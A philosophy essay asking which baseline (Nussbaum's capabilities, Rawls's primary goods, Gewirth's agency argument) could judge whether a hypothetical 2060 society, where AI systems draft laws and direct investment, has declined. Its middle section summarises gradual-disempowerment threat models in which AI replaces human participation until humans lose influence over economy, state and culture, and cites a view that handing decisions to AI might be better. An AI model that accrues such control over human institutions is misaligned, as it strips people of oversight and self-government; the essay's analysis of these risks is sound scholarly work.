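# Capability lists, primary goods and overlapping consensus as baselines for judging social decline

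## What is a claim of social decline, and why does it need a baseline?

A decline claim is the claim that a society has become worse, not merely different. People make such claims about schools, religious observance, public trust and family life. The usual reply is that the speaker just prefers the old arrangement. This reply is hard to answer because "worse" always means worse by some standard, which is the claim's baseline. If the baseline is only the speaker's own taste, or a year the speaker remembers fondly, people with other tastes and memories have no reason to accept the claim. Philosophers have drawn up several short lists of human goods, mostly to work out what a just society owes its members or what makes a life go well. It is an open question whether such a list could also serve as a baseline that people with different values would accept.

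Suppose that in 2060 people live longer than they did in 2026 and are content, but have little say in how their society runs. AI systems draft the laws and direct most investment, and elections still take place but change little. An observer from 2026 calls this a loss, but a resident of 2060 replies that nothing is missing.

Part of this dispute is factual. Mortality tables show whether people live longer, and surveys give some idea of whether they are content. Influence is harder to measure, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. The observer and the resident could agree on every such figure and still disagree about whether the society is worse, because the claim also has an evaluative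 part that more data will not resolve.

The two parts are harder to separate than this suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilization goes, and puts human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The score depends on how agency is assessed, and choosing a method means judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The resident might point out that people in 2060 choose their own work, friends and homes, and lack a say only over budgets and statutes. So the observer has to specify which influence has shrunk before arguing that this is bad.

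### Three kinds of baseline

The observer's most natural baseline is a past state, 2026, but a critic will notice that this is the year the observer comes from. Measured instead against a century in which most adults had no vote, the politics of 2060 might look unremarkable. *Against Conservatism About Value* makes a related objection to people who think we should preserve valuable things even when an alternative would be better. It argues that a known psychological bias towards the status quo would produce this intuition whether or not it were true.

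The observer could instead compare 2060 as it is with 2060 as it would have been. This is a counterfactual baseline, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) contains a precise version for one person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index of disempowerment at time $t$ is

$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{alone}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{beh}]$$

where $u_0$ is the person's goals at the outset and $x_0$ the starting situation. $V_{u_0}^{alone}(x_0)$ is what that person could have attained, judged by those goals, with no adviser. $\mathbb{E}[V_t^{beh}]$ is the expected value, judged by the same starting goals, of the path the person is actually on. A positive difference is a loss. The definition works because the goals stay fixed and "no adviser" has a clear meaning. The paper sets aside the case in which the relationship changes the person's goals, since the reference point would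 then move too.

A whole society's goals change over thirty-four years, and "without AI" could mean many things, such as no AI at all, slower AI, or the same AI under stronger parliaments. Each gives a different imagined 2060. Nobody can observe any of them, and whoever is judging decline is free to pick the one that makes the real 2060 look bad.

There is a further problem, which I think is the deeper one.

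Someone who has chosen a state of society to compare with, such as 2026 or an imagined 2060, still has to decide which differences count and whether each is for better or worse before ranking the two.

A fixed list of goods supplies a baseline. The observer scores the society on the same items at both dates being compared, and the reasons for including an item need not mention any date. The choice of items can still be arbitrary, but people can at least argue about it directly.

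The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out a parallel set of options for defining harm to future people. An action might harm people by making them worse off than they were before, by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, or by leaving them below some threshold. Only the threshold version applies to people whose existence depends on the action. Everyone under thirty-four in 2060 was born after the observer's date of 2026, and many of them would never have existed if history had gone differently. Those people cannot be worse off than they were in 2026, or than they would have been in a world without them, but they can still have too little. This does not refute a claim that the society as a whole has declined, but the claim cannot rest on these residents being worse off than they would have been.

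Thresholds also have a drawback. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief steals a rich man's new convertible. The owner stays far above any plausible threshold, so a pure threshold view implies that the theft does not harm him, which is hard to believe. Similarly, a society could lose a great deal of political participation and stay above a modest minimum. For persons, the entry discusses counting an event as harm if it leaves someone either below the threshold or worse off than they would otherwise have been. An observer can judge societies in a similar way with a list of goods, by checking both whether an item has fallen and whether it has fallen too far.

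### Shifting baselines

Baselines can also move without anyone choosing to move them. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same, so no generation measures the full decline. The shifted baseline can also be written into law, since some statutes require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of twenty years earlier, when it was already depleted.

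Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, illustrated the point with photographs of trophy catches at Key West, Florida, taken in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. His caption describes the 1980s anglers as "still happy and proud", but their pride, though real, is not evidence about the state of the sea.

The comparison between fisheries and the contented residents of 2060 holds only in part. Fish stocks can be measured independently of what anyone thinks of them. Pauly also reports that the world's catch had been falling since the late 1980s, despite increasing effort, and that over-reporting from China had long hidden the fall. Researchers could correct the error because a tonne of fish is the same quantity in every decade. Records of who made which decisions could provide a similar measure of political influence, and might show that people in 2060 have less of it than they suppose.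 But if people in 2026 value a say in government and people in 2060 do not, these records could not show which group is right about how much influence is worth.

### Gradual disempowerment and changed values

The 2060 case is a mild form of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. They start by observing that these systems now give people roughly what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer the systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread.

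If AI systems do the work instead of people, both kinds of steering weaken. The paper's analogy is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue and so has less reason to heed its citizens. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. One social system cannot easily make up for the failure of another. If the state redistributes AI profits to people who no longer earn wages, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. By the end of the process, humans cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and they may be unable to secure even their own survival.

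Hardly anyone would need a philosophical baseline to call that end point, absolute disempowerment, a decline. It is harder to judge what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. They argue that in the economy this would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life never fell. But in culture they describe it as "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry mainly that people would be less able to correct harmful trends later.

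*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, disputes both halves of the claim. On the facts, it argues that humans would still own capital and could tax AI earnings, so if AI systems reliably serve human interests, power is far more likely to become concentrated among a few humans than to be lost by humans altogether. On the evaluation, it points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to better-motivated systems could be an improvement.

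A more general objection is that, even if the forecast is correct, a society whose values have changed may have lost nothing by its own standards. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is vulnerable to this objection because they define a well-aligned society as one that satisfies what humans want, and they acknowledge that culture shapes those wants. If the culture of 2060 has taught people not to want a say, a society that denies them one can still fully satisfy their wants. They also concede that many societal systems lack external reference points for measuring their alignment.

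In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) argues that human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would give our descendants values foreign to ours even if nobody had built AI. He adds that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of the changes that made the present.

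Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, doubts that humanity ever had much control to lose. Nobody decided that farming should displace hunting and gathering, or that states and slavery should follow. He suggests more precise worries: that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings, that people will be unusually dissatisfied, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to take charge of its future. The 2060 case rules out dissatisfaction by stipulation. The other two worries might apply, but each needs its own argument for why the influence or the chance matters to people who do not miss it.

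Some philosophers would go further and count the residents' acceptance in favour of their society. *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments* argues that if we will later adopt a practice, that is some reason to believe the practice is good. The strength of that reason depends on how the later view came about. According to *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson thinks that past values changed mainly through competition, accident and economic or technological change, and less through rational reflection. If so, the residents' acceptance in 2060 is weak evidence that their society is good. But the convictions of 2026 came about in much the same way, so the observer cannot simply rely on them instead.

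One alternative is to measure decline by something other than satisfied wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control, at the scale of humanity, as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. The residents of 2060 could have everything they want and still lack that capacity. Whether lacking it makes their society worse is still a question of value, but people can now ask whether this specific capacity belongs on a list used as a baseline.

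### Two senses of pluralism

Any such list has to cope with the variety of human values, and philosophers use "pluralism" for two kinds of variety. One is value pluralism, the view that there are many basic values, which the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin held. *Pluralism*, a chapter in a Routledge handbook, describes his view that the most basic human values are objective, cannot be reduced to one another, often conflict and have no common measure. Value pluralism is a thesis about the structure of value and does not make values a matter of opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* notes that a pluralist may or may not believe in objective moral truths.

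The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "comprehensive doctrines" for religious, moral or philosophical views that cover much of what is valuable in life. In *Public Reason Revisited* he treats it as a basic feature of democracy that reasonable citizens hold conflicting doctrines of this kind. He calls this reasonable pluralism. It is an observation about what happens when free people think for themselves, so even a monist who believes that pleasure is the only good can accept it. For this reason, Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, considers Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading, though he does not accuse Rawls of confusing reasonable pluralism with the view that there are many goods.

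Berlin and Rawls raise different problems for an observer judging social decline. If Berlin is right, even one person with perfect moral insight might be unable to say whether longer lives make up for a lost say in government, because the two have no common unit. A baseline drawn from a single doctrine will fail to persuade many reasonable people if Rawls is right, however accurate its author's calculations.

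### Thin baselines and the four tests

The common response to reasonable pluralism is to use a thin baseline, which names only a few general goods and leaves open what else makes a life or a society good. A thick baseline is a full picture of the good society, such as a religious tradition might offer. It supports many judgments about decline, but it mostly convinces people who already hold the tradition. Larmore describes the liberal version of the thin approach, in which political principles should rest, as far as possible, on a minimal morality that reasonable people can share despite their different views of the meaning of life.

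Thinness can go too far, and it is no protection against the other difficulties. A baseline for decline claims has to pass four tests:

1. Independence from any favoured date. The case for the baseline must not rest on how things stood in a chosen year. "As much political influence as people had in 2026" fails.
2. Acceptability to rival value views. People with different comprehensive doctrines must be able to accept it. "Obedience to God's law" fails.
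3. Determinacy. Some possible change must fail the baseline. "People should live well" is useless until someone says what would count as living badly.
4. Resistance to drift. Drift is the redefinition of a baseline by the very social change that it is meant to judge. "People should be content" fails, because the change may itself have produced the contentment.

The tests are hard to satisfy together. Vague wording makes a baseline easier to agree on but less determinate. Resistance to drift can also conflict with acceptability, because the residents of 2060 have values too, and if they reject an item, some of the people being judged do not accept it.

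The main candidates for a baseline are three kinds of list. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's central capabilities are ten things that every person should have a real opportunity to do or be, up to a threshold. Rawls's primary goods are the rights, opportunities and resources that citizens need whatever their aims. Objective-list theories of wellbeing hold that several things are good for a person whether or not that person wants them.

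## What is on Nussbaum's list, and is the choice of items justified?

Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities, a term she shares with the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who pioneered their use in judging how well people are doing. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or voting. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not they use it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference with Mahatma Gandhi's fasting in protest against British rule in India. Like a famine victim, the fasting Gandhi was not well nourished, but he could have eaten and the famine victim could not.

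*Capabilities and Human Rights* (Nussbaum, 1997) uses the same contrast to argue that governments should aim at capabilities and leave the functionings to each citizen. A devout person with plenty of food may fast, and someone with every opportunity for leisure may prefer to work all the time. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to go to school so that they have the capabilities as adults. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* gives the example of the Amish, a Christian community in the United States, who believe that taking part in politics is wrong but can still support everyone's right to vote.

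Claiming that capabilities have declined is therefore different from claiming that behaviour has changed for the worse. If turnout falls because people would rather do something else on election day, nobody has lost the capability to vote. Unlike the Amish, the residents of the imagined 2060 have lost a capability, even if none of them misses it, because elections there change little and a resident who wanted an effective say could not have one.

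Nussbaum distinguishes a person's innate equipment (basic capabilities), their developed abilities (internal capabilities), and those abilities together with circumstances in which the person can use them (combined capabilities). Her list consists of combined capabilities, so a law that permits something is not enough to create a capability on the list. A woman who could do a job well, but whose family will beat her if she leaves the house, has the internal capability to work but lacks the combined one. Combined capabilities can also depend on other people's choices. Robeyns (2017), in *Core Ideas and the Framework*, gives the example of a family that can afford higher education for only one child, where the younger son has the opportunity only if none of his older siblings has taken it.

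Capabilities are harder to measure than functionings. A survey can count the people who are ill more easily than the people who had no real chance of being well. Nussbaum accepts that researchers will sometimes have to use achieved health as a stand-in for the capability to be healthy.

Sen himself points out that capabilities also leave out what he calls the process aspect of freedom. He imagines a woman, Natasha, who has already decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. Sen thinks no account of people's opportunities can deal with this aspect adequately. In a harsher example, he notes that women tend to live longer than men when given equal care, so a planner who cared only about an equal capability for long life might give women worse care. This would be unfair to women,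 but a record of capabilities alone would not show the unfairness.

### The ten items

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and proposes ten capabilities as its central requirements. In the version in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, everyone should be able to do or have the following:

1. Life: live to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: be in good health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
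3. Bodily integrity: move about freely, be safe from violence at home and outside it, and have opportunities for sexual satisfaction and a choice about having children.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: use a mind that education has developed, with freedom of speech and worship, and have pleasant experiences.
5. Emotions: love, grieve, and feel gratitude or justified anger, without fear and anxiety stunting these feelings.
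6. Practical reason: form a view of what a good life is and reflect critically on how to plan one.
7. Affiliation: live with other people and care about them, and have the social conditions for self-respect, including protection from discrimination.
8. Other species: live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laugh, play and enjoy leisure.
10. Control over one's environment: take an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, hold property, and seek work on equal terms with others.

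Each item has a threshold below which a person has too little of it, no matter what else that person has. Nussbaum holds that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it guarantees every citizen all ten items up to this level. She leaves the exact level partly to each country's citizens, legislature and courts. Germany, for example, may reasonably restrict speech in ways that would be excessive in the United States. The standard is still high, and Nussbaum (2014) describes the content of the list as "intentionally demanding".

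A surplus of one item cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Nussbaum calls the items "separate and indispensible components", each different in quality. If the people of 2060 live longer but have fallen below the threshold for political control, the extra years do not make up for that loss. A government may have to prioritize some items temporarily, but a society that neglects one item to promote the others is still unjust. Nussbaum treats the items much like constitutional rights, which a government should not override to make the country richer, though she allows that an emergency might justify suspending some of them.

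The rule forbids offsetting, but the items can still affect one another. Literacy is one of the best ways to give women political influence, and a woman who can earn money outside the home is better able to protect herself from domestic violence. So a fall in one item may be an early sign of trouble in others.

None of the ten items mentions a date, and a society can plainly fail any of them, so the list makes a good start on two of the four tests, independence and determinacy. It is less clear why the list should contain these ten items. The concept of a capability does not settle this because, as Robeyns stresses, it is neutral about value. Capabilities can be good, trivial or terrible. Where the law ignores rape within marriage, for example, husbands have the capability to commit it, and nobody should want to protect that capability. Whoever draws up a list therefore needs a separate argument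 for the selection.

### Sen's case against a fixed list

Sen declines to make a definitive selection for three reasons. The first is that people need lists for different purposes. When the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him in 1989 to help develop what became the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of basic quality of life, they used a very short list so that they could calculate the index from available statistics. A study of hunger and a theory of human rights would each need a different list.

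Circumstances also change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and to worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen argues that internet access has since become an important capability for all Indians. His third reason is that people learn from argument even when their circumstances stay the same. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier theorists had hardly recognised. A list fixed before that debate would have left this freedom out of every later assessment.

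The weights are as much a problem as the items. Sen thinks food should come before shelter when people are starving, but shelter may deserve more weight where people are well fed but exposed to the weather. He would leave such questions to public reasoning, meaning open and informed discussion that includes criticism from people outside the society. In his view, a capability belongs on the list if the case for it survives that discussion.

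Sen objects to a list that theorists treat as complete and final, but he accepts lists in general. He writes them himself, expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list, and calls Nussbaum's extremely useful for setting out minimal rights against deprivation. Nussbaum does not claim that her list is complete or final, and she has revised it. After visiting development projects in India, she gave more weight to bodily integrity, dignity and control over one's environment. The 1997 version required protection from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and caste. The later version added sexual orientation and replaced a right to employment with a right to seek employment on equal terms.

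The remaining dispute is whether a theorist should commit to a particular list. Nussbaum replies to Sen that a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms matter, because freedoms conflict. Rich people's freedom to make large campaign donations reduces the worth of everyone else's vote, and a factory's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Someone who supports freedom only in general has no way to choose between these conflicting freedoms.

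The strength of people's wishes cannot decide which freedoms belong on the list either. Some motorcyclists would pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum nevertheless counts voting as a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet as trivial. When she raised the general problem with Sen, he answered that freedom, like male strength, is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. She finds this unconvincing because some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

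She also argues that Sen has a list in practice. He writes about health, education and political liberty as if every country ought to secure them, and he would not accept a nation's view that girls' education is optional. If so, they disagree only about how long the list should be and how openly to state it.

Robeyns distinguishes the capability approach, a general framework that needs no list, from capability theories, which apply the framework to particular purposes and may well need one. On this view, it is a mistake to criticise Sen for not supplying a list with his framework, and Nussbaum is right to supply one because she is building a partial theory of justice. A claim of decline is also a particular application, so it needs a list. But Sen's first reason still has some force here, because Nussbaum chose her items to define what a society owes its members, and a society might decline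 in something no government owes anybody, such as the quality of its music.

Leaving the selection to public reasoning also requires prior commitments. Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, points out that Sen treats deliberation as valuable although no deliberation established its value. People also cannot discuss a list openly without free speech, some education and access to the discussion, so anyone who relies on Sen's procedure has already accepted a few of Nussbaum's items. This gives some support to those items, but not to others such as play and concern for other species.

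### The argument from a truly human life

Nussbaum's early writings contain an argument meant to support the whole list. One important source is *Aristotle on human nature and the foundations of ethics*, an essay from 1995. She had noticed that Greek myths explore what it is to be human by describing beings who are almost human, such as gods who never die, or the Cyclopes, who live without a community and respect no duty to strangers. Her argument turns this into a method:

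1. Imagine a creature that resembles us but entirely lacks some capability, such as reasoning about how to live.
2. Consider whether we would recognise its life as a human one.
3. If we would not, that capability is part of how we understand ourselves.
4. Someone who still denies its importance must show that our self-understanding is different from this, or persuade us to revise it, or give in, or else declare that their own idea of being human is not ours.
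5. Declaring this has a high cost, because these are beliefs by which people define themselves, so most will give in.
6. What is so central to a human life has a moral claim on other people's support.

Nussbaum applies the method to each item. Life is on the list because we would hardly recognise as human a creature that could not die, or that placed no value on staying alive. Concern for other species is on it because we would also hardly recognise as human a creature that treated animals exactly as it treated stones. About play, she writes that a whole society unable to laugh would strike us as both strange and frightening.

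At step 5, objectors' own conduct sometimes shows what they would lose by rejecting an item. Someone who argues that human beings are self-sufficient is seeking other people's agreement, and someone who argues that reason is unimportant is using reason to do so. Nussbaum therefore calls the argument self-validating, though she does not rely on catching everyone in a contradiction. A person can consistently choose a life without reflection, and the argument only shows how much that person would have to give up.

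The method concerns what people find essential when they reflect, so it does not depend on biology. It also does not depend on choosing a particular year as the baseline. In her later work, Nussbaum relies more on the hope that people with different comprehensive doctrines will agree on the list, which is a separate argument.

### Cruelty and the Humorless Warrior

Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell (2013) are sympathetic to the capability approach but think that this argument fails. They first object that it admits too much. Cruelty and physical aggression are as recognisably human as laughter, and a creature incapable of either might not seem human. The method above should therefore put them on the list, but Nussbaum leaves them out. She explains that only abilities that have passed an ethical evaluation have a claim on our support. This is sensible, but it means that the question of what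 counts as human determines the list only in part, at most. The ethical evaluation is also selecting the items, and it needs a standard of its own.

Their second objection is that people can lead human lives without some of the items. They imagine a man called the Humorless Warrior, who is normal except that he hardly ever laughs, never jokes and would rather fight than talk. He is unpleasant company but plainly human. At step 5, he can say that humour is worthless to him without abandoning much of his self-understanding.

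Nussbaum can answer that nobody is forcing him to laugh, because the list protects only the opportunity. Claassen and Düwell reply that he still pays taxes towards other people's opportunities for play, and that as a child he would have gone through an upbringing designed to develop his own. He may fairly ask why the state should support this view of a good life and not his. They conclude that anyone drawing up a list must first select the human capacities that have moral importance, and then select those important enough for the state to protect. The idea of a truly human life does not provide a rule for either selection.

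The Warrior is a weaker counterexample to including play on the list than to Nussbaum's method in general. Her remark was about a whole society that could not laugh, so one grim man living among people who do laugh does not test it. Claims of social decline also concern whole societies, so her version is the relevant one. But the remark proves less than she needs. A society of Warriors would strike most of us as strange and frightening, but it would still be human, and its members might say the same about ours.

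Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum’s Political Philosophy*, identifies a further difficulty with the thresholds. The thought experiment concerns creatures that lack a capability entirely, whereas Nussbaum sets her thresholds far above zero, at the level that human dignity requires. People can be well below that level and obviously still be human. Katzer's example is a slave in ancient Rome, who had no political control at all.

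One could set a higher standard by asking what people in many cultures have thought necessary for a good life, rather than a merely human one. Katzer doubts that this would produce Nussbaum's list. Most literature comes from societies that took inequality for granted, and some of it defends inequality. The Roman historian Livy reports a parable that likens the classes of a city to the parts of one body, each with its proper place. Nietzsche admired the sovereign individual who has mastery over lesser people, and on that view a good life for everyone is impossible. A reader would need some other principle to justify setting such texts aside. Katzer thinks Nussbaum has one in her idea of human dignity, which already includes the moral equality of all human beings. Equal political rights follow quite naturally from that equality, but reflection on what is good for a human being is not enough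 by itself to support them.

By 2060 the residents have lost political control, the item for which the argument from a truly human life is weakest. They are no less human than their grandparents, so to show that they have too little control, the observer who thinks that 2060 is worse than 2026 will need the premise that people are equals who should share power, or a different argument for including political control on the list.

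### Gewirth's argument from agency

Claassen and Düwell find a different argument in the work of Alan Gewirth, for a time Nussbaum's colleague at the University of Chicago. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth replaces the idea of being human with the idea of being an agent, someone who acts voluntarily and for a purpose. He wants conclusions that an agent cannot deny without self-contradiction, which would be stronger than Nussbaum's appeal to the cost of denying them. The argument has six steps:

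1. An agent who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good, at least for herself. If she sets out to watch every episode of *Star Trek*, watching them has value for her, even if it is a waste of time.
2. She must then regard the necessary means to her purpose as good too.
3. Some means are necessary whatever the purpose, such as being alive. Gewirth calls these the generic goods and groups them under freedom and well-being.
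4. Since other people could deprive her of these goods, she must want them not to interfere.
5. She must therefore hold that she has a right to freedom and well-being.
6. Her only ground for claiming this right is that she is an agent. She must therefore accept that every other agent has the same right.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, under which each agent must act in accord with the generic rights of others as well as her own. He claims only that anyone who acts is committed to the principle, not that it is true independently of what agents think. The rights cover help as well as non-interference, so they could support schools and hospitals.

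Philosophers have disputed every step, but the move from the fourth to the fifth matters most. At step 4 the agent needs something and wants others to leave it alone. At step 5 she holds that they have a duty to do so, which is a different kind of claim. A chess player can need and want her opponent to overlook a threat to her queen without thinking he has a duty to. Gewirth answers that if the agent denies having the right, she accepts that others are permitted to interfere, which contradicts what she wanted at step 4. But it is not clear that this is a contradiction, because she can think that others do nothing wrong by interfering and still be determined to stop them. If this objection is right, generalising at step 6 shows only that every agent has reason to want freedom and well-being for herself.

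That would be a serious failure for a theory of rights, but a baseline for judging decline might still work. Someone who claims that a society has declined has to identify losses that people with very different aims would recognise as losses, but does not have to show that anybody violated a right. Steps 1 to 3 go some way towards identifying such losses. Monks and stockbrokers disagree about how to live, but both have to be alive, able to act and free from coercion to live as they choose.

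The argument from agency also helps with Sen's worry about changing circumstances. The principle can stay fixed while the goods that agents need vary with their surroundings. If people in India can no longer find work or deal with officials without the internet, then internet access has become one of those goods.

It also implies a ranking, which Nussbaum would resist. Gewirth puts basic goods such as life and bodily integrity first, because a person could not act at all without them. Next come the goods she needs to keep her present ability to achieve her purposes, and then the goods that would increase it. Claassen and Düwell suggest ranking Nussbaum's capabilities in the same way, by how necessary each is for agency, so that life would come before play. They agree with her that each capability is distinct and that a just society would secure all of them. But when a society cannot secure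 them all, they think a theory should offer more guidance than saying that every choice is tragic.

### Which items would survive?

Claassen and Düwell propose taking practical reason off the list and using it to select the other items, so that a capability stays only if practical reason requires it. They expect this test to remove humour, sex and relations with other species. They do not apply it to all ten items, but the likely result is fairly clear for most of them. Life, bodily health, freedom of movement and safety from assault would stay, since an agent can do little without them. Enough property or income to carry out a plan would also stay, as would the education and freedom of thought in the fourth item, though perhaps not the pleasant experiences it also includes.

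Emotions and affiliation are harder to place. Severe anxiety can prevent a person from acting, and nobody becomes an agent without years of care from other people, so parts of both would return to the list as means to agency. Love and friendship would no longer be listed for their own sake. Nussbaum also gives affiliation, along with practical reason, a special role in shaping how people exercise all the other capabilities, and Claassen and Düwell acknowledge that she would have to give up that role for affiliation.

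Political participation is the most important uncertain case. A resident of 2060 who chooses her own work, friends and home is an agent by any ordinary standard, whether or not her vote counts. But Gewirth's idea of freedom includes a long-range and effective ability to control one's own behaviour, as well as unforced choice in the present. If others write all the laws, the resident keeps her choices only as long as they leave her alone. This is a reason to keep political control on the list as a safeguard. The strength of that reason depends on how insecure her other freedoms would be without that control, so an observer who used it would have to produce evidence of the insecurity.

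Nussbaum's argument against Kant and the social-contract theories that followed him also applies to any list that rests on agency alone. She objects to dividing a human being into a rational person, who has dignity, and an animal, who merely has needs. Human reason belongs to a mortal animal, and illness and old age can impair it like any other bodily function. Everyone begins life in a long period of dependency, many people end in another, and some never have the mental powers that independence requires. An infant will at least become an agent, but a list of what agents need offers little to someone who never will. A society could therefore stop caring for such people without lowering its score on that list.

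The shorter list would also miss some changes that affect everyone. Suppose people in a future society stayed healthy, educated and free to pursue their plans, but could no longer play or form friendships. This would count as a loss under Gewirth's criterion only if it eventually made them less able to act. It would count as a loss immediately under Nussbaum's list, but her best argument for including play and friendship is that most of us, on reflection, could not imagine giving them up.

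## Are Rawls's primary goods a less controversial baseline?

Nussbaum had to say what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and her critics attacked that claim. John Rawls tried to claim less by relying on primary goods, which people can use for almost any purpose. A missionary and a professional gambler could both want more of them while agreeing on little else.

The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defined primary goods as things that every rational person presumably wants, whatever else that person wants. Rawls argued that people's plans of life have different ends but all need certain means, and that people with more of those means can generally expect more success. Some are natural goods, such as health, vigour, intelligence and imagination. Others are social goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and a sense of one's own worth. Rawls used only the social goods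 to judge whether institutions are just, because institutions control rights and incomes much more directly than they influence health.

This definition left it unclear what would show that something is a primary good. For example, it didn't settle whether wealth would come off the list if a survey found that many people had no use for it. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) called the original account a serious weakness of the book, because readers could not tell whether the list depended only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He chose the moral ideal and redefined primary goods as the things people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life.

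In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) described primary goods as the social conditions and all-purpose means that citizens generally need to pursue their own ends and develop two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Rawls reprinted the lecture in *Political Liberalism* (1993), by which time this was his settled view.

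The revision makes the list less likely to change when people's wants change. Under the 1971 definition, a society that taught its members to stop wanting political rights might seem to have removed those rights from the list. Under the later definition, the rights would not drop off the list just because citizens stopped wanting them.

### The five kinds of goods

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, gives five kinds of primary goods, all of them social:

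1. Basic rights and liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the rule of law. Citizens need these to develop and use both moral powers.
2. Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with diverse opportunities to choose from. These let people pursue different ends and change their minds about them.
3. The powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility, which give people scope to use their social and self-governing capacities.
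4. Income and wealth, which help with a wide range of ends.
5. The social bases of self-respect: the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth and pursue their ends with confidence.

The fifth item covers the institutional support for self-respect, not the feeling itself. The social bases of self-respect include equal rights and everyone's public recognition that citizens have them. An outsider can check that a servant in a caste society lacks these, even if the servant is cheerful. Rawls wanted every item to be publicly observable in this way, so that people could compare their situations without first agreeing on how to measure happiness.

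Rawls's list also gives the observer from 2026 a reason to count political control, which was hard to support with Nussbaum's argument from a truly human life, because citizens need the political liberties to exercise their sense of justice. Rawls allows that these liberties may matter mainly as protection for other liberties, but he thinks this is enough to give them priority over economic gains. In 1971 he had considered people who give up some political rights for large economic returns, and his principles forbid this exchange even when those rights would have brought them little influence.

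Rawls holds that the political liberties should make the exercise of citizens' moral powers free, informed and effective. A vote that changes little is hardly effective, so people in 2060 could have lost something he values even if everyone can still vote. His main worry was that rich citizens would have more influence than poor ones, but in 2060 all citizens might have equally little. A test that measured only inequality between citizens would miss this loss.

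All this depends on the premise that citizens are free and equal, and Rawls accepts that people would recognise his conception of the person as liberal. Someone who believes in a natural hierarchy of rulers and ruled has no reason to accept that premise. The primary goods are therefore less controversial than Nussbaum's ten capabilities on the question of how to live, but not on the question of who should have power.

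Rawls could have tried to avoid assuming an ideal of free and equal citizens by basing his list on the average needs of people who follow existing religious and moral doctrines. He considers this method and rejects it. For judging decline he was right to, because the average would change whenever the doctrines did. But his own starting point is not entirely fixed either. He draws the ideal from the convictions and traditions of modern democracies, and residents of 2060 who no longer shared those convictions might regard it as an opinion from 2026.

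Leaving out natural goods creates a different problem. Suppose a new disease shortens most people's lives, while rights, incomes and hospitals stay as they were. On Nussbaum's list, this is a loss of life and bodily health, but nothing on Rawls's list has directly changed. The omission is reasonable in a theory of justice, since the disease may be nobody's fault, but most people would think a society had become worse if its members now died at fifty.

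### Sen's conversion objection

Amartya Sen's best-known criticism of primary goods is that people differ in what they can do with them. Suppose two people each have an income of $30,000, and one of them cannot walk. She must spend $8,000 a year on a powered wheelchair and adapted taxis to reach places that the other reaches on foot or by bus. Their incomes are equal, but she must either go out less or spend less on everything else.

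In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen compared how several theories would treat a disabled person. Utilitarians want to maximise total happiness, so they would give an extra dollar to someone else if it would add more to that person's happiness than to hers. Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged, gives her neither more nor less because of her disability. A theory that equalised everyone's total happiness would help her only if she was unhappy.

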